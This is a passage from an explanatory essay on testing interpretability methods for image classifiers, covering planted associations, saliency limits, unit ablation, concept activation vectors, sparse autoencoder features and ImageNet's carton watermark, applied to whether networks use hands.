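These comparisons can expose a false positive, but they can't show whether the method would find a real association. To test this, researchers can plant an association and check whether the method finds it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues retrained networks on ImageNet with a small share of the photographs altered. In one case, they pasted a smiley face into photographs and labelled them "bullfrog". The retrained ResNet-50 then classified 95.8 percent of new photographs with the smiley face as bullfrogs.

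The team applied 16 saliency methods to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using 100 photographs with such patches, and measured how closely each map matched the patch's location. The baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, the method that mask scores are based on, consistently beat the baseline. Five other methods, including LIME, did modestly better than it on average, and the rest did not.

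This is encouraging for mask scores, but the planted patches were large and strongly tied to one class. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features, and a pair of hands is such a set. They also warn that planted associations may be much easier to find than natural ones. The test was about locating the evidence for a known class, whereas someone scoring a hand wants to know which classes a known region supports.

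A variant of their method comes closer to answering that question. They relabelled some photographs containing forks as "cicada", and the retrained network then classified 30.8 percent of photographs with forks as "cicada". One could do the same for hands, using an unrelated class such as "cicada", then check whether that class rises in the ranking for hand regions but not for forearms. If it doesn't, the scoring method is too insensitive for its negative results to mean much. Because retraining changes the network, this would test the scoring method, not what the original network encoded.

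### When people judge what a feature shows

Someone has to look at the regions that activate a unit, or at a list of class names, and decide that they mean "hand". Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, found a flaw in a common way of testing such judgements. In the study, updated in March 2026, 481 participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be right half the time.

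Participants could often choose correctly without recognising the feature. If one group of images showed animals and the other did not, matching the general subject was enough. In the second experiment, the team therefore picked weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes when those had too few.

| Features shown | Original test | With matched subjects |
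|---|---|---|
| Single channels of a ResNet-50 | 78.8% correct | 76.2% correct |
| Directions that combine channels | 83.5% correct | 85.1% correct |

The matching slightly lowered the result for single channels, and the advantage of combined directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. The two experiments had different participants, so the small changes in each row may be partly due to chance. After reviewing the trials, Colin and colleagues concluded that the matching had only partly solved the problem.

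A test with hands would have the same flaw. If the strongly activating regions show hands and the others show birds and landscapes, a participant can succeed just by picking the regions that show people. A stricter test would take the weakly activating regions from photographs of the same classes and include forearms, faces and gloves. In a blind test, raters could see only the top five class names for each region, without the picture, and say whether the names came from a hand, other bare skin or the background.

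## Testing whether the network uses the object in its decisions

Huang and Chang's experiment with counted shapes showed that a probe can read information that has no effect on a network's output. In a network that averages its last feature map, simple arithmetic explains how the same could happen with hands. Suppose a hand moves the activation vector at its position by a distance a along a direction d. The position's score for class c then changes by

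change in score(c) = a × (w(c) · d)

A probe can detect hands if the vector a differs reliably between hands and other regions, but hands change the score for class c only if w(c) · d is also nonzero. For example, if fingers move a two-channel vector along (1, −1) and the weights for "tench" are (1, 1), the product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the probe detects fingers easily even though they don't change the tench score. If the product is the same for every class, all the scores change by the same amount and the decision stays the same.

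*Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that when properties such as part of speech were removed from language models' activations, high probe accuracy did not mean the network used the property in its main task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes an intervention study that concluded, by contrast, that probes can identify information the network uses.

### Why saliency cannot settle it

A saliency map that highlights the hand looks like better evidence, because it is calculated from the class score. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of these methods cannot guarantee a correct answer. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

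- Completeness: the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another popular method.

Suppose the output depends on a single feature, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the photograph, and the output is 0 for the baseline and 2 for the photograph. Between these points, the output might rise steadily, reach 2 halfway and stay there, or climb to 3 and fall back to 2. By completeness, the feature's contribution is 2 in all three cases. But reducing the feature slightly from 1 would lower the output in the first case, leave it unchanged in the second and raise it in the third.

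The theorem concerns any test that uses only a feature's contribution to infer how the output responds when that feature changes within a given range. For such a test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of finding none when none exists. Each is calculated for the network on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the test can't be guaranteed to do better.

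The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, and that the family of possible networks includes piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second condition. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't establish how a particular trained network behaves. It also doesn't apply where the output is known to be linear, as in the last layer of an averaging network. For extremely small changes, the plain gradient gives the right answer.

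Bilodeau and colleagues then ran experiments with trained networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if brightening a pixel would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. Five methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did about as well as guessing. On tables of numbers, the simpler methods sometimes did much better. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas a hand covers thousands. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a positive result for methods that assign contributions to groups of features, though under different assumptions.

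Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly which change matters and then running the network on changed inputs. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of the cases where the output really depends on those pixels by a given amount, with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

People can also misread saliency maps. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, which named the right class with varying reliability. They measured how much each network relied on the picture by testing its accuracy on photographs without captions. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. They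 got the right answer only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Removing the hand, the fish or both

For a photograph of an angler with a tench, the relevant changes are to remove the hand and keep the fish, to remove the fish and keep the hand, and to remove both. Together with the full photograph, they form a two-by-two design. These tench scores are invented:

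| | Fish present | Fish removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand present | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| Hand removed | 11.5 | 4.0 |

With the fish present, the hand adds 14.0 − 11.5 = 2.5 to the score. Without the fish, it adds 5.0 − 4.0 = 1.0. The hand's average effect is 1.75, and the interaction is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so the hand raises the score more when there is a fish next to it. The full score of 14.0 is the sum of 4.0 for the rest of the scene, 1.0 for the hand alone, 7.5 for the fish alone and 1.5 for the combination. A saliency method has to divide the 1.5 between the hand and the fish by some rule, but this design measures it separately.

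A lower "tench" score matters for the decision only if the competing classes don't fall as much. Suppose "coho" is the strongest competitor and drops from 9.6 to 7.9 when the hand disappears. The lead of "tench" then shrinks from 4.4 to 3.6, so the hand contributed only 0.8 to the lead. The drop in the "tench" score and the drop in its lead are both worth reporting, along with how often the predicted class changes.

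Removing the hand tests its effect only in its original setting. Pasting it onto new backgrounds, such as a wall, a street or a lawn, shows whether it has a similar effect there.

In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) cut out ImageNet's labelled objects and pasted them onto abstract patterns and real scenes. Accuracy fell sharply for several classes of objects that people wear or hold. The accuracy figures are averages over several networks, with fewer networks used for the shower cap and the harmonica.

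| Class | Original photograph | Abstract background | Real background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearskin | 95.3% | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| Pickelhaube | 84.6% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Shower cap | 84.5% | 20.2% | 12.8% |
| Harmonica | 98.5% | 36.0% | 34.3% |

A cut-out of the hat or harmonica presumably leaves out most of the person, so the networks may have relied on heads, faces and hands. But the results may instead be due to poor cut-outs. Piekarek and Szyc rated the cut-outs only "questionable" for the bearskin and pickelhaube, and "ok" for the other two classes. On real backgrounds, a ResNet-152 lost 14.2 percentage points across all classes, but 9.3 points across the classes with very good cut-outs.

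### Sham edits

Every edit changes more than the object. Removing a hand can leave a visible seam, a blurred patch or a leftover shadow, and the fish may appear to float in mid-air. Pasting adds sharp edges and mismatched lighting. In the two-by-two table, the full photograph is the only unedited image, so some of the hand's apparent effect may come from the editing itself.

A sham edit applies the same procedure without removing the object, and serves as a control in the same way as the comparison mask does for mask scores. One can control for the removal of the hand by using the same program to remove an equally large patch of grass that is equally close to the fish. One can control for pasting by cutting the hand out and putting it back in its original place. If the sham removal lowers the tench score by 0.7 with the fish present and by 0.5 without it, subtracting these drops from the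 hand's effects leaves 1.8 and 0.5, so the interaction is 1.3.

Removing a bare forearm instead of grass would again separate hands from skin.

A single photograph proves little, because the network may respond to some accident of the scene. With 100 independent photographs, an average corrected effect of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 4, the approximate 95 percent interval is

1.8 ± 1.96 × 4/√100

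or about 1.0 to 2.6.

### Switching off units

Editing the photograph shows whether the pixels of the hand matter, but not which part of the network uses them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested which units mattered in a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They switched off some of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well the network distinguished each kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would score 50 percent.

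| Units removed | "Ski resort" against other scenes | Choosing among all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for one scene detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, although nobody had labelled the objects in the training photographs. Across scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

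These results are strong evidence that each decision depends on a few units, but weaker evidence that it depends on snow or trees, because Bau and colleagues selected the units by the damage their removal caused and then looked up what they detect. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured the damage on others, so the selection did not inflate the measured damage. To test whether the network uses hands to predict "tench", one would select units that respond to hands, without looking at their effect on "tench", and then switch them off.

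The result should be compared with the effect of switching off random units that match the hand units in number and average activation. Switching off a nearly silent unit changes almost nothing, so an unmatched control would make any active unit look important. Accuracy should also be measured for each class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy for some classes.

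However, a channel's activation is a poor measure of its influence on the decision. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 contributed to the highest class score, and pointed out that a highly active channel can lower a score. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together. Removing about 2 percent of a layer's channels, chosen from the groups most closely tied to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy for that spider and had little effect on other classes. Selecting channels by their activations was less reliable and required removing more of them. So if switching off the channels most active on hands has no effect, the network may still use hands through other channels.

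### Removing a direction

If information about hands is spread over many channels, one can remove the direction that a linear probe has found. For a direction d of length 1,

new h = h − (h · d) × d

If h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h · d = 2.6, and removing the component of h along d leaves (1.44, −1.08). With weights of (1, 1) for "tench", the score at this position falls from 4 to 0.36. The removal does not change the score if the class weights are at right angles to d, as with the unused fingers.

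*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) notes that researchers usually compare such an intervention with a random one. But removing a random direction is too weak a control. In a layer with 2,048 channels, a random direction accounts on average for 1/2048 of the squared length of an activation vector, so removing it barely changes the activation. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the one removed for the hand. An even better control uses a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels or on forearms, again matching the size of the change.

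Removing one direction may also leave some information about the hand behind. Belinkov describes studies that train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat. The more this procedure removes, the more it may damage unrelated information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this collateral damage and warns that it makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the output. It also points out that if removing either of two properties has the same effect, the experiment cannot show which one the network relies on. Removing "hand" and removing "skin" could easily have the same effect.

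### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues use a direction without removing it. Their method tests how a class score would respond to a small push towards a concept chosen by the researcher:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as hands, and random counterexamples.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the examples, is the concept activation vector, v.
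3. For each photograph of a class, such as "tench", calculate the sensitivity, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, multiplied by v.
4. Count the photographs with a positive sensitivity.

TCAV score = photographs with positive sensitivity / all photographs of the class

If the sensitivity is positive in 70 of 100 tench photographs, the score is 0.7. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence.

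Any set of pictures produces some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and use a t-test, corrected for multiple hypotheses, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. They used this test to reject a misleading result in which dots seemed important for zebras in one layer.

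They also tested whether networks associate dumbbells with arms, as Google's generated pictures had suggested. Using only 30 pictures per concept from an image search, they found that "arms" was more important for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Arms are not an ImageNet class, so this is evidence that the network is sensitive to an unlabelled object.

A concept can pass the t-test even if its influence is small. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is about 4.5 standard errors from 0.5. That is highly significant, although the concept hardly matters. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of the concept's influence on each photograph, not its size. In the last layer of an averaging network, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score from each run can only be 0 or 1.

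Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that this counting makes the score unstable when a concept's influence is weak. If the sensitivity is close to zero, tiny differences between concept vectors can flip its sign, and more examples don't help. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. They also recommend training one vector on all the examples instead of dividing the examples among many vectors.

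The vector itself has weaknesses. It depends on which random examples are drawn and on chance in the classifier's training, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025). *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, mix with related concepts, and depend on where the concept appears in the picture. The vector also depends on the choice of negative examples, as any linear probe does. Kim and colleagues offer the option of training the vector on one concept against a related one, here hands against forearms.

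Even a good vector shows only how the score would respond to slightly more of the concept, not how much the hand in the photograph contributed, so it complements ablation but can't replace it.

### Landing gear and windows in an aircraft classifier

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) both edited images and intervened on the network. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2 percent accuracy. None of the labels named aircraft parts. Sharma then used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the activation vectors from the network's last 7 by 7 grid as combinations of 8,192 features, preserving 99.8 percent of the vectors' variation.

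Sharma looked at the 50 image patches that activated each feature most, and chose eight features that seemed to match something recognisable.

| Main pattern | Other patterns | Most common aircraft among the 50 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Flap track fairings (housings under the wing) | Parts of the fuselage | A330, 36% |
| Cockpit area of old warplanes | Nose | DHC-1, 78% |
| Rear landing gear | Engine area | Boeing 737, 100% |
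| Strut of the rear landing gear | Fuselage and engine areas | Dash 8, 100% |
| Windows of business jets | | Gulfstream, 90% |
| Struts between a biplane's wings | | DH-82, 98% |
| Areas around wing and engine | | Boeing 747, 100% |
| Windows of airliners | | Boeing 737, 78% |

None of the eight features matched only one part. For three of them, the top 50 patches all came from a single family of aircraft, so "landing gear" may be too general a name for a feature that responds to the underside of a Boeing 737.

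In the first experiment, Sharma blurred the position where a feature was most active, or a 3 by 3 block of positions around it, and compared the result with blurring a random part of the same photograph. In the second, Sharma set the feature to zero and passed the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network. Reconstruction alone changes the output slightly, so Sharma measured the effect of removing the feature against a reconstruction with nothing removed. The figures are averages over the eight features.

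| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's score | Fall in its lead | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's position | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random position | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 by 3 block around the feature | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
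| Remove the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0% |

Blurring the regions affected the predictions, but removing any single feature had little effect. The difference was greatest for the flap track fairings, where blurring the block around them changed 54 percent of the predictions, while removing the feature everywhere lowered the correct class's score by 0.012. Of the eight features, the one for wing and engine areas had the largest effect, at only 0.237.

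Sharma's explanation is that the evidence is spread over several features and positions, so removing one feature may understate the importance of the part it represents. Blurring removes everything in the region, including details that the feature doesn't describe, so a large effect from blurring a hand would show that the network uses something in that area, but not that it uses a "hand" feature.

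Both controls were probably too easy. A random block may contain mostly sky, while the target block is on the aircraft. A random feature is likely to be inactive in most photographs, because the autoencoder keeps most features near zero, so removing it would usually change nothing. Blurring other parts of the aircraft and removing equally active features would be stricter tests. The study also covers only one network, one layer and eight features that Sharma selected by hand. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features next.

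### The watermark on cartons

Researchers have tested one suspected case, in which networks use a watermark to recognise cartons. Many of ImageNet's training photographs for "carton", a cardboard box, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often giving the name of a carton factory or a person to contact there. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes earlier work that used saliency maps to identify a VGG-16's reliance on the watermark. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) saw the same reliance in a ResNet-50, whose saliency maps for cartons highlighted the watermark.

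None of the cartons in the validation photographs has the watermark, and the ResNet-50 recognised only 48 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of photographs overall. This also suggests that the network uses the watermark to recognise cartons, though cartons might just be hard to recognise.

To test the suspicion, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation photograph. The watermark was the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times.

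| Network | Change in overall accuracy | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32 | −8.7 points | +34 points |
| ViT-L/16 | −6.2 points | +34 points |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | −4.4 points | +12 points |
| Average of all networks tested | −10.7 points | +26.7 points |

The fall in overall accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because writing across the middle of a photograph could disrupt any prediction. The rise for cartons is much harder to explain that way. In the ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" over all photographs also rose by 7.56 percentage points, from 0.07 percent. A photograph of a goldfish, for example, was classified as a carton once the writing was added.

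Adding the watermark to photographs of cartons raised the ResNet-50's probability of "carton" by 42 percentage points. The softmax function could make this rise larger than the rise for other images even if the watermark and the box don't interact. If the watermark multiplied the odds of "carton" by 7.4 in every image, a probability of 0.1 percent would rise to 0.7 percent, and one of 40 percent would rise to 83 percent. An analysis of interactions should therefore use class scores rather than probabilities.

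Other lettering served as a control. Six different Chinese characters raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 22 points, the English word "shortcut" by 8, and the letters from a to l by 4. With 50 validation photographs per class, a gain of 4 points is only two photographs. The network therefore responds to something more specific than text across the picture, but less specific than the exact wording.

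Li and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, using photographs with random watermarks. Adding a watermark then lowered overall accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 25.4, and raised accuracy on cartons by 14 points instead of 30. The earlier layers hadn't changed, so a probe on their activations would detect the watermark as well as before, even though the network now relied on it much less.

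The effect may extend beyond one class. *Mark My Words* (Bykov et al., 2023) argues that these watermarks affect other classes besides "carton", contrary to common belief. A test that adds hands to photographs should therefore record all 1,000 class scores. One could paste hands beside fish and tools and on empty backgrounds, paste forearms of the same size in the same places as a control, and see which scores rise only with the hands.
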